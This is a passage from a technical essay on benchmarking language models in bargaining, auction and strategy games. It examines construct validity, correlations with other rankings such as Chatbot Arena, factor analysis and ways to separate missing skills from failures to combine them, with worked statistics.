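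Google DeepMind's bargaining study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, used a version of this remedy. The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people in groups of three. They then gave groups of language models and groups of statistical agents the same starting positions, so no type of player got easier games.

The game uses chips in two, three or four colours, and each player starts with ten of each colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. On each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another. If Ada values blue chips at 90 cents and Ben values them at 20, he can sell her some for green chips and both will gain.

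The researchers also calculated the most a group could gain if someone who knew all the values redistributed the chips without making anyone worse off. The statistical agents achieved 74% to 80% of this maximum. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

The statistical agents are Bayesian, meaning they start with probabilities for their rivals' values and update them as evidence arrives. Each agent assumes that other players will accept any trade that leaves them better off, so when a rival refuses a trade, the agent rules out any values that would have made the trade profitable for that rival. The agent then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

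That assumption held in the study because the agent played only against other Bayesian agents, which follow this rule. People may turn down a small gain if they think an offer is unfair. The agents' 80% therefore measures what careful inference can achieve against opponents who behave as expected, and it doesn't predict how the agents would do against people.

People and GPT-4o had similar totals but traded differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. In a mixed group, that generosity would probably benefit its rivals. The study never had people and GPT-4o play together, so we don't know who would win.

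GPT-4o also often made trades that left it without the chips for a better offer later. The researchers judged these trades with hindsight, so the trades don't necessarily show a failure to connect bargaining with saving. In their example, a player gains $1.80 from a trade, then can't accept another that would have earned $2.00. Taking the $1.80 was sensible, since nobody knew that the better offer would come. Prompting the models to draft several offers and choose the best made little difference, so a more elaborate harness doesn't always help.

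A human baseline also depends on which humans take part. DeepMind recruited people online for half an hour and paid them according to their gains. Zhu and colleagues used business students who had just finished a negotiation course. Against these students, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus when haggling over a property and 46% in a job negotiation. The job negotiation result is consistent with no difference in skill. Cattle Trade has no human baseline yet, but Müller and Müller suggest adding one, partly to learn whether beginners also avoid the models' worst mistakes.

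### Repeating a negotiation benchmark

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024. Six agents, all running the same model, negotiate over five issues in a construction project. Each has private scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A deal succeeds if at least five of the six agents reach their minimum, including the two with a veto.

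Some findings about behaviour held up. An agent told to be greedy scored higher, and an agent that others were told to undermine did worse. But greed and sabotage didn't reliably prevent agreement. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 55% to 90% when one agent tried to sabotage the talks without targeting a particular agent, though each figure comes from only 20 runs. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found a similar increase with one greedy agent and have no firm explanation for it.

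They found no support for the claim that the benchmark allows an objective comparison of models, because the order changed from game to game. These are the success rates for three models:

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Base, reworded | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

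With 20 runs, a result of 55% has a confidence interval of 34% to 74%, so some of these changes could be due to luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for Mistral Small's failure in every run of Game 3.

The prompt also affected scores. With all four of its planning aids, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 60% of runs. Its success rate fell to 5% when Carrasco Pollo and colleagues removed only the instruction to consider the others' preferences, but was 65% when they removed all four aids. Qwen2.5-72B stayed between 80% and 95% whatever they removed. The measured gap between two models can therefore depend on which prompt they are both given.

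They also found that a fault in the harness caused much of what looked like agents revealing their secrets. If a model left out the tag marking its public answer, the software sent its private notes to the other agents, so a formatting mistake could look like a failure to keep secrets.

Finally, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original rule-based baseline. In that program, each agent improves a proposed deal one issue at a time, starting with the most important, but the original paper doesn't define importance precisely enough. Their version takes the issues in random order. It succeeded in 63% of base games, compared with 37% for the original, so GPT-4o mini's 55% falls between the two baselines.

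## Whether other benchmarks predict results in these games

Even if Cattle Trade ranked its players in the same order every time, it might be measuring the wrong thing. The ranking might reflect how well players combine bidding with bluffing, or only how carefully they read a prompt. In psychology, a test's construct validity is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure. One way to check it is to see which other tests rank the players similarly.

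### Agreeing with the right tests

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that this check needs both convergent evidence, that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence, that it agrees less with tests of different abilities. For example, a correlation of 0.8 between two auction tests is weak evidence that they measure auction skill if both also have a correlation of 0.8 with a spelling test.

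Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that two tests can agree because they use the same method. They recommended measuring at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. For trading agents, one method could be a separate test and the other could be the logs of a combined game. These invented figures show a good result:

| | Auction test | Bluffing test |
|---|---|---|
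| Quality of bids in the game | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Quality of bluffs in the game | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The auction test predicts bidding better than bluffing, and the bluffing test does the reverse. The correlations of 0.70 and 0.60 should also be higher than the correlation between the two tests. If the two tests correlate at 0.9, they may both be measuring how well a model handles their shared format.

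If integration is an ability of its own, some models should do better in Cattle Trade than their scores on separate tests predict, and the same models should also do better than predicted in SidConArena. If they do better than predicted only in Cattle Trade, the difference is probably due to luck or something peculiar to that game.

The published results can't show whether other benchmarks predict results in these games, because the benchmarks mostly test different models. None of Cattle Trade's seven models is among the 13 in the bargaining test TERMS-Bench. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 appear in both TERMS-Bench and Vending-Bench Arena and rank in the opposite order, but two models are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

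### Cattle Trade against two general rankings

Müller and Müller compare their ranking with two others. Chatbot Arena rates models by showing people two anonymous replies and asking which they prefer. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines scores from a set of standard tests. Their comparison has no Index score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so the Index ranks run from 1 to 6.

| Model | Rank in Cattle Trade | Chatbot Arena rating (rank) | Index score (rank) |
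|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 1,474 (1) | 46 (1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2 | 1,439 (3) | 34 (6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1,453 (2) | 43 (3) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 4 | 1,423 (4) | 42 (4) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5 | 1,406 (6) | 44 (2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 1,408 (5) | 37 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7 | 1,380 (7) | – |

Müller and Müller don't calculate correlations, but their figures are enough to do so. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

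ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For Chatbot Arena, four models are out of place by one rank each, so Σd² = 4 and

ρ = 1 − 24/336 ≈ 0.93.

For the index, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is out of place by four ranks, GPT-5.4 Nano by three and Haiku by one. This makes Σd² = 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 and

ρ = 1 − 156/210 ≈ 0.26.

The missing model accounts for little of the gap, since Chatbot Arena's correlation over the same six models is still 0.89.

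The agreement with Chatbot Arena is unlikely to be luck. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven models, only 17 would match the Cattle Trade ranking at least as well as Chatbot Arena does. By contrast, about a third of the possible orders of six models would match it at least as well as the index does. But a rough 95% confidence interval for the index's correlation of 0.26 runs from −0.7 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be almost as high as the one with Chatbot Arena.

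Müller and Müller suggest that games like theirs depend on abilities that static benchmarks miss and conversations partly capture, such as keeping track of a changing situation. That may be true, but two models account for nearly all of the disagreement with the index. Removing Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite raises the correlation to 0.70. If GPT-5.4 Nano is also removed, the remaining four models are in the same order in both rankings.

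Different reasoning settings may explain some of this. GPT-5.4 Nano's index score comes from its "xhigh" reasoning setting, but it played Cattle Trade at low effort. The index scores for Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku also come from versions with reasoning turned on. Müller and Müller don't give a reasoning setting for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's index score, so it isn't clear whether settings help explain its gap, which is the largest.

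Noise in the game results is a less likely explanation. If TrueSkill's uncertainty estimates are right, measurement error accounts for only about 10% of the variation between the seven models' ratings. That much error would still allow a correlation of up to about √0.9 ≈ 0.95 with a perfectly measured ability, far above 0.26.

Neither ranking tests bidding, bargaining or bluffing, so the 0.93 correlation isn't convergent evidence that Cattle Trade measures these skills. It may even be a reason to doubt that it does, because people voting on chat replies aren't judging whether a model can save money for an auction. The simplest explanation is that better models tend to do better in both the rankings and the game.

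### Why unrelated tests can agree

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to spell better, because they are usually older and have had more schooling. Language models also differ in size, training and age, and these differences affect almost everything they do.

Suppose each model has a general ability g, and its standardised score on test i is

xᵢ = aᵢg + √(1 − aᵢ²) × uᵢ,

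where aᵢ measures how much the test depends on general ability and uᵢ is everything specific to the test. If the specific parts of two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is aᵢaⱼ.

If a is 0.9 for an auction test, a spelling test and a combined game, then every pair of them has a correlation of 0.81, even though the spelling test doesn't measure any skill specific to the game.

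Now suppose the auction test and the game also share a specific skill in bidding, so that their specific parts have a correlation of 0.5. The overall correlation between them rises to

0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 0.91.

The case for a shared bidding skill now depends entirely on the difference between correlations of 0.91 and 0.81. Seven models are too few to detect that difference, because the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.81 would run from about 0.15 to 0.97. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude 0.91 would take about 31 models.

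Comparing models of similar general ability would reduce the correlation between benchmarks that comes from general ability. Similarly, children's foot size and spelling both improve with age, so comparing only ten-year-olds would remove most of the link between them. Researchers often include models from very weak to very strong instead, which makes a benchmark look good at telling models apart but also raises its correlation with other benchmarks.

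General ability might contribute to success in these games. A model that reads instructions more accurately will bid, bluff and spell better. In that case, the correlation between benchmark scores and game results is evidence that the games reward careful reading, but not that they measure how well a model combines skills.

### Puzzle games and school subjects

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) compares games with other benchmarks on a larger scale. It adds the platform game Super Mario Bros and the courtroom drama Ace Attorney to the four puzzle games from the harness experiments. The comparison covers eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and 20 established benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding, physics and language.

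The rank correlations formed a plausible pattern. Results in Sokoban correlated with results in mathematics and coding, and results in Ace Attorney correlated with those on a language test. Results in Tetris and 2048 resembled those on tests of pattern recognition. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros because its scores varied too much from run to run.

They then used low-rank matrix factorisation to look for a few hidden abilities that could account for the whole table of scores. This method approximates the table by giving each model a level of each ability and each benchmark a weight for each ability. For example, if a benchmark has weights of 0.7 on coding and 0.2 on language, a model with levels of 8 and 5 should score about 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6.

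The researchers describe four abilities: language and general knowledge, coding, puzzle solving, and physical reasoning. Sokoban mainly involved puzzle solving and physical reasoning, Ace Attorney language and general knowledge, and Candy Crush a mixture of coding and puzzle solving. They conclude that games test combinations of abilities that other benchmarks usually test separately.

This is a claim about what the games require, and it doesn't establish that models have trouble combining the abilities. The pattern also rests on eight models. The researchers predicted each game's ranking from five subject scores and a constant. Their predictions had a correlation with the actual results of 0.93 for Sokoban and between 0.83 and 0.86 for Candy Crush, Ace Attorney and Tetris. But a regression with six adjustable numbers can fit eight results well by luck. If the five predictors were random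 noise, an ordinary regression would on average explain 5/7 of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85. This comparison is only approximate, because the fitted weights are all zero or positive, which suggests the method was less flexible than an ordinary regression.

For 2048, the correlation was just 0.25. There was little variation to predict, because the eight models scored between 106 and 129 with the full harness, and random play scored 100.

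Memorisation can also make scores on a game correlate with scores on other tests. Fans have posted transcripts of Ace Attorney online, and the models that could reproduce the script most closely tended to play best, with a correlation of 0.77 across 11 models. The researchers then changed the names, paraphrased the text and told the models to reason from the evidence. Among six models, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant, but that is too few models to conclude that it had disappeared. Memorisation is less of a problem in Cattle Trade because the deck is shuffled.

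### What training on a game reveals

The same researchers also tested the link between Sokoban and mathematics more directly by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simple Sokoban puzzles. If the two drew on the same skill, practice at Sokoban should help with mathematics.

| Task | Before training | After training on Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Small Sokoban boards | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Larger Sokoban boards | 5.9% | 9.0% |
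| Simplified Tetris | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a grid | 9.0% | 29.5% |
| Online shopping | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| School mathematics | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Database queries | 25.0% | 17.5% |

Training on Sokoban helped with other spatial puzzles but not with mathematics. The model was already good at school mathematics, so it had little room to improve there. A model trained only on school mathematics got better at mathematics but hardly improved at Sokoban, even though it had started at 11.3% and had plenty of room to improve.

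The correlation across models is compatible with the lack of transfer. Companies that build strong models train them on both mathematics and planning, so the two abilities rise together even if they are distinct. However, the transfer result comes from one small model trained briefly, and a larger model might show more transfer.

Training raised the shopping score from 7.0% to 19.1% when the prompt required the model to write out its reasoning, but the untrained model scored 37.9% without that requirement. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the model getting used to the prompt's format.

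For trading agents, the corresponding experiment would be to train a model on auctions alone and test whether it then wins more games of Cattle Trade. If it does, it must have been losing some games because it lacked skill at bidding.

### Word games and cognitive tests

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, came closer to the design that Campbell and Fiske recommended. They gave eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters three kinds of test. The first was large sets of questions with fixed answers, MMLU and BBH. The second was conversational games, such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using forbidden words. The third was tests of single abilities, such as working memory, logical reasoning and emotional intelligence.

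Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had similar scores on the MMLU and BBH question sets but performed very differently in several games. The games therefore measured something that the question sets did not, though it may have been just the ability to follow the rules.

Momentè and colleagues compared the tests using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two tests order pairs of models. Eight models form 28 pairs. If two tests put 23 pairs in the same order and five in opposite orders, tau is (23 − 5)/28 ≈ 0.64.

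Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both games and benchmarks such as MMLU. Working memory and emotional intelligence had statistically significant correlations only with games, which would make sense if players have to remember a conversation and understand their partner. But the difference between games and benchmarks is smaller than this suggests. Working memory had a tau of 0.62 with one game, Private/Shared, and 0.50 with MMLU. If two of the 28 pairs of models had been ranked the other way, tau for MMLU would have been 0.64, which counts as significant elsewhere in the same results.

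The discriminant evidence is worse. In Private/Shared, a customer fills in a form with the help of a service agent, and a third party keeps asking the customer what the agent already knows. A test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, should predict success in this game, but its correlation with the game (tau) was only 0.33. The correlation was 0.98 for the test of emotional intelligence, in which models rate the feelings of characters in a dialogue. The theory of mind test correlated much more strongly, at 0.69, with a version of the word-guessing game Wordle.

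With 84 coefficients and eight models, some odd results are inevitable. Even if none of the tests were really related, about four of the 84 would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. Momentè and colleagues call their interpretation of the social skills speculative and say the field needs better tests of single abilities.

The ability to follow instructions predicted success in every game compared, with a tau between 0.62 and 0.76, and instruction following had a tau of 0.64 with MMLU. The game scores depend partly on how many games a model completes, so a model that ignores the required format loses points whatever its other skills. This looks like the shared-method problem that Campbell and Fiske warned about. The problem is smaller in Cattle Trade, where badly formatted replies were rare, but an agent that writes valid JSON can still overlook a rule.

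None of these games involves money or bidding, and the models are from 2024, so the figures don't apply to economic games. Matching a game to the right single-ability test is probably difficult for economic games too.

### Looking for hidden skills

Psychologists studying human intelligence developed factor analysis to try to separate general ability from particular skills. The method starts with the correlations between many tests and finds a small number of hidden factors that could produce them. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the test and the factor are related. The squares of a test's loadings add up to the fraction of its variation that it shares with other tests. An auction test with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 shares 0.64 + 0.16 = 80% of its variation with other tests, and the remaining 20% is specific to the test or noise.

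*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 60 models and 44 tasks and found eight factors. It used language models to suggest names for the factors, such as "Long-document comprehension" and "Social & ethical judgment". Two models with nearly equal ratings in Chatbot Arena, 1,322 and 1,316, had quite different profiles on these factors. A single rating can therefore hide differences that would matter for predicting results in an economic game.

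The factors often don't match the tasks' names. Two tests of question answering, GPQA and TriviaQA, loaded on different factors, while a summarisation task and a mathematics task loaded on the same one. This is a reason not to assume that two negotiation benchmarks measure the same skill, since one might mainly test arithmetic and the other politeness.

It would be easy to conclude from the eight factors that models have eight separate skills, but the method assumes from the start that the factors are uncorrelated. It also can't determine on its own whether there is a general ability. Suppose an auction test and a bluffing test have these loadings:

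| | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|
| Auction test | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Bluffing test | 0.80 | −0.40 |

Factor A looks like general ability, and factor B distinguishes good bidders from good bluffers. The correlation between the tests is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48. But we can rotate the factors by 45 degrees and get this instead:

| | Factor C | Factor D |
|---|---|---|
| Auction test | 0.85 | 0.28 |
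| Bluffing test | 0.28 | 0.85 |

Now there appear to be two skills, bidding and bluffing, and no general ability. The correlation is 0.85 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.85 ≈ 0.48, the same as before. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so researchers usually choose the one that is easier to interpret.

The tasks also share some methods. All 44 involve classifying or generating text, and a single model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the answers to the 19 generation tasks. If DeepSeek-R1 favours a certain style, models that write in that style will score higher on all 19, and this pattern may appear in the analysis as a skill.

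Maimon and colleagues offer a tool for checking whether a new benchmark adds anything to existing ones. Applied to Cattle Trade, it would show how much of the variation in the models' ratings the eight factors explain. If they explained 90%, the rest could be noise, and there would be little sign of a separate ability to combine skills. If they explained only 40%, the game would be measuring something else. That could be the ability to combine skills, but it could also be bidding, which none of the eight factors describes.

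### Stronger models and weaker opponents

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on how Chatbot Arena ratings relate to strategic play. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, using each model's Chatbot Arena rating as a measure of its capability. The models divided up items, negotiated a treaty or decided together which public projects to fund. The games had up to ten agents and varied in how strongly the agents' interests conflicted.

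As capability increased, agents created more surplus together, but the stronger ones also took more from the weaker ones. Suppose two weak agents create a surplus of 80 dollars and split it evenly. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, the pair might create 100 dollars, of which the stronger agent takes 65. The weaker agent then gets 35 dollars instead of 40, even though the total surplus is larger.

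*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on the same project, compares the outcomes with theoretical standards to determine which are unfair. For items and treaties, the standard is the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. When two people divide 100 dollars and get nothing if they disagree, an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 70–30 split gives 70 × 30 = 2,100. For public projects, the standard is Lindahl cost sharing, in which people pay in proportion to what a project is worth to them. If a park costs 45 dollars and is worth 60 to Ada and 30 to Ben, she pays 30 and he pays 15.

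The thesis reports the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating treaties. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the conference abstract, which describes the treaty game as the one least affected by differences in capability. The thesis also reports that agents in the public projects game had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce.

These results make it more believable that Chatbot Arena ratings predict success in Cattle Trade. The general pattern across more than 30 models is much less likely to be due to chance than a correlation across seven. But *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that greater capability no longer brought steady improvement when competition was intense, and players in Cattle Trade compete directly for every set. All three games also test negotiation, so they don't show whether ratings predict how well agents combine bargaining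 with auctions and bluffing.

Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably improve their bargaining either. GPT-5.4 Nano might therefore stay in the lower half of the Cattle Trade ranking even at the reasoning setting that earned it second place in the index. The evidence is mixed, however, since GPT-5.5 did better with more reasoning in every RevengeBench game.

In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before losses from delay. More capable models did better at this, but how the two sides divided the surplus depended heavily on which company had made each model. Differences between companies were about as large as differences between strong and weak models from the same company, so a weaker model from one company could take a larger share than its overall ability would suggest. A general rating may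 therefore predict how much surplus two agents create together better than it predicts which of them gets more of it.

### When a skill doesn't predict its own use

The correlation can also be low when a test measures a skill that the game clearly needs. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate over several issues at once and gave some of them information about what the other side valued. These agents understood the preferences and described them accurately early in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably get better deals.

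The records of individual turns help to explain why. Suppose Ada is buying a van from Ben. She cares most about the price, and she knows that he cares most about being paid quickly. She should offer quick payment in return for a lower price. The agents often offered what the other side wanted without asking for what they wanted in return. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, even when these had little to do with what either side valued.

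Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to state, before each offer, what they would concede and what they wanted in return. Individual turns looked more strategic, so a judge who scored only the turns would have reported an improvement, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

The 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* would have scored well on a test of what the other side wanted, but their scores would have predicted little about their deals. The rank correlation between the accuracy of their beliefs and the surplus they captured works out to only about 0.36. If results from a combined game disagree with those from single-skill tests, it is therefore worth checking whether the tests predict performance in a simple negotiation before concluding that the game is flawed.

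High correlations wouldn't rule out a failure to combine skills either, because they depend on the models' order and not on how well they play. An agent's integration gap is the amount by which its result falls short of what its single-skill scores predict. Suppose those scores predict that three agents would earn 8,000, 6,000 and 4,000 points in a combined game if they combined their skills properly, but they actually earn 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000. The predicted and actual results correlate perfectly, even though each agent's integration gap is half its predicted result.

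Researchers would miss this if they based their predictions on the same three agents. They would find that an agent with twice the skill earns twice as many points, predict scores of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and conclude that there was no gap. To find a gap that all the models share, they need to base their predictions on something else, such as a program or a person with similar scores on the separate tests.

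## How to tell a missing skill from a failure to combine skills

Suppose Ada wins a game if she gets three decisions right (how much to bid, when to bluff and how much money to save) and loses it otherwise. On separate tests, she gets each decision right 90% of the time. If her errors are independent, she will win

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of her games. She loses more than a quarter of them without having any trouble combining the skills. If she won only 50%, the shortfall of 23 percentage points would be her integration gap.

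A small gap could easily be luck. If she plays 100 games, and each 90% figure comes from 100 test questions, the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points. Only a win rate below about 61% would be clear evidence that something goes wrong when she has to make the decisions together.

### Where the prediction comes from

Press and colleagues described a similar shortfall in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), they asked GPT-3 models questions that require two facts, such as when the author of a book was born. The gap is the share of questions where a model knows both facts but gets the whole question wrong. Newer models also have this gap.

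*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) instead multiplies a model's accuracies on separate school mathematics problems and compares the product with its accuracy when the problems are chained in pairs, so that the answer to the first is a number in the second. Cheap models scored well below that product, even when they matched expensive models on the ordinary problems. This is a reason to take the stronger claim about Cattle Trade seriously, since that claim also concerns mostly cheap models.

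Multiplying the scores for each decision assumes that errors are independent. Suppose Ada misreads one game in ten and gets all three decisions wrong in it. She still scores 90% on each decision, but she wins 90% of her games. If her errors never fall in the same game, she wins only 70%. A win rate of 75% is slightly above the 73% predicted by multiplication, but 15 points below what she would achieve if her errors always fell together. If her true win rate is below 70%, she must be deciding less well in the game than she did on the tests.

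The multiplicative rule also assumes that a single bad decision loses the game. If any two good decisions were enough, she should win 97% of the time, and a win rate of 80% would be 17 points below the prediction instead of 7 points above it. In a real game, her rivals also make mistakes, and the luck of the draw can make a bad bid succeed or a good one fail.

Researchers could avoid both assumptions by adding deliberate mistakes to a program. For example, they could take TrackerAgent, the best of the Cattle Trade programs, introduce errors into 10% of its bids and 10% of its bluffs, and count how often it still wins. That win rate would be a fairer prediction for a model with the same error rates, provided the program's mistakes reduced its chances of winning about as much as the model's did.

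Outside games, the gap is sometimes so large that these details hardly matter. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. For example, someone tidying a garage has a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and must store the electrical items in a weatherproof cabinet. The model has to work out how many items go in the cabinet. The models also answered each step as a separate question.

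| | First step | Second step | Product | Both steps right | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94.4% | 95.6% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.0% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 75.5% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

For these models, the product of the accuracies on the two steps is within a point of the share of questions where both steps were right, so treating the steps as independent was a good assumption. The models' accuracy on the whole question was 17 to 35 points lower, while people had no gap.

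The same models had little or no gap on two older sets of questions, in which both steps were the same type. Alazraki and colleagues think mixed questions are rare in the models' training data. If so, a gap in a trading game might shrink with practice.

### Single decisions cut from the game

In one game of Cattle Trade, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite challenged a rival for a goose despite having no money to offer. The simplest way to find out why would be to save that position and show it to the model many times outside the game, along with similar positions from other games. Each time, the model would choose between an auction and a challenge. Programs could then play out both options to see which was better.

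If the model still chose the hopeless challenge when given that decision alone, it would be bad at that decision, and we wouldn't need a failure to combine skills to explain the mistake. If it chose correctly there but not during play, something else in the game would be the cause, such as a long record, misleading notes or an earlier plan.

This experiment can mislead if the cut removes the reason for a decision. For the café owner, a question that leaves out the grinder tests bidding, and one that includes it tests whether the model can combine skills, so researchers need both versions. The wording can also help the model too much. For example, "You have no money. Will you challenge?" draws attention to the fact the model overlooked.

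Müller and Müller don't report a test of this kind. The nearest evidence is *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), in which 17 models played eight games against each other. Before each move, the models had to answer two or three smaller questions that a program could mark. Most of the games, including Othello, Pong and Connect Four, are not economic. The closest to an economic game is Negotiation v2, in which two players divide a set of items that they value differently.

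Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between the models' average scores on the smaller questions and their average results was 0.92. For Negotiation v2 alone, it was 0.80. The smaller questions in that game were what the opponent's latest proposal was worth to the model and what its own proposal was worth. Both need only multiplication and addition, but the best model got 57% right. An agent that can't work out what an offer is worth will bargain badly whether or not it can combine skills.

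General ability probably accounts for much of this correlation, as with other correlations between benchmarks. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would surely do better at the arithmetic.

In poker, however, the correlation was only 0.32. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.68 out of 1 on questions about its cards and odds but lost chips overall, while Gemini-Pro scored 0.10 and won. A result like this can come from a missing skill even when it looks like a failure to turn good judgement into good bets. When Lin and colleagues looked into a similar result for Llama 3.1 70B, they found that it sometimes mistook a weak hand for a strong one, such as two pair for a full house, then bet heavily and lost everything. A few mistakes in reading cards lost more chips than many correct answers could win, and an average that counts every mistake equally would not show this.

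Scores on the smaller questions can also understate a model's skill. DeepSeek-R1 tied o1-preview 8–8 at Connect Four but scored 0.18 on the questions, compared with 0.85 for o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 often didn't report its intermediate answers in the form the prompt required. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that the model was poor at the parts of the game but very good at combining them.

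The questions also change how the models play. GPT-4o prompted with these questions won 14 of 20 tic-tac-toe games against a copy of itself told only to reason step by step. A model that has just written down the relevant facts is more likely to use them, so the results don't show how well it would have connected those facts without the questions.

### The same game with one mechanism removed

A second experiment would compare the full game with two simpler versions, one with only auctions and one with only challenges. Points from different versions aren't comparable, so each score would be measured against that of a reference player, such as a program that can play all three. Suppose a model earns 90% as much as the program in each simple version but only 50% as much in the full game. Multiplying the two simple-version scores gives a prediction of 81% for the full game, 31 percentage points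 above the model's actual score.

Removing one mechanism from the game changes what the others require of players. Without challenges, nobody needs to keep a 10-coin card for defence, so spending everything on a good animal may be sensible. A reckless bidder could do well in that version and badly in the full game because the full game requires better bidding.

The Cattle Trade software supports some useful comparisons, although Müller and Müller report results only for the standard game. Its smallest preset has two players, three types of animal and sets of two cards, and lasts about 20 turns. This version still involves bidding, bluffing and saving, but there is much less to remember. If a model did much better relative to the programs here than in the standard game, it was probably struggling with the standard game's length.

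Another setting replaces the repeated rounds of bidding with one sealed bid and lowers any bid the player can't afford, so players can't overbid or raise their own bids. If the weaker models caught up under this rule, those mistakes were hurting their results more than they seemed to. Müller and Müller don't describe a setting that turns off challenges or the buy-right, so removing either would probably require new code.

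*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison like this using Diplomacy, which isn't an economic game. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, competing for 34 supply centres. They can negotiate before moving, but their promises aren't binding. The table shows how many centres each model held at the end of a game without negotiation and a game with it. The three models took turns playing the same countries against the same opponents.

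| Agents in the game | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| 3 | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

o1, a reasoning model from 2024, lost ground every time. It was one of only three models, out of ten, that could win a simplified game against passive opponents with no negotiation. In another game with six models, the others accepted 67% of its proposals, the highest rate of any model. It therefore seemed good at moving and at persuading, yet did worse when it had to do both. Of the published results from games, this comes closest to the pattern an integration gap would produce.

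Yao and colleagues suggest that negotiation disrupted o1's planning. There are other possible explanations, though.

The other players could negotiate too, and they may have gained more from it than o1 did. With three or more agents, they could also ally against the strongest player, although that can't explain the drop when o1 had only one opponent.

o1's orders didn't become less successful either. In the four-agent game, it made 64 attacks without negotiation and 12 with it, but its success rate rose from 44% to 83%. If its planning had fallen apart, more of its attacks should have failed. In the six-model game, o1 sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, so it may have talked itself out of conquests. An agent with fewer armies also gives fewer orders, so the fall in attacks could be partly a result of losing ground.

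Yao and colleagues appear to have run only one game for each cell of the comparison, so luck also affects the results. It would help to repeat the games many times and add a version in which o1 stays silent while the others talk. If o1's performance dropped as much in that version, its opponents' negotiations would be the more likely cause.

### A program that makes some of the decisions

A third experiment would let a program make one type of decision while the model makes the rest. In Cattle Trade, the program could do all the bidding, and the model could handle the challenges and the buy-right. If the model's win rate rose from 15% to 40%, poor bidding would seem to have been holding it back.

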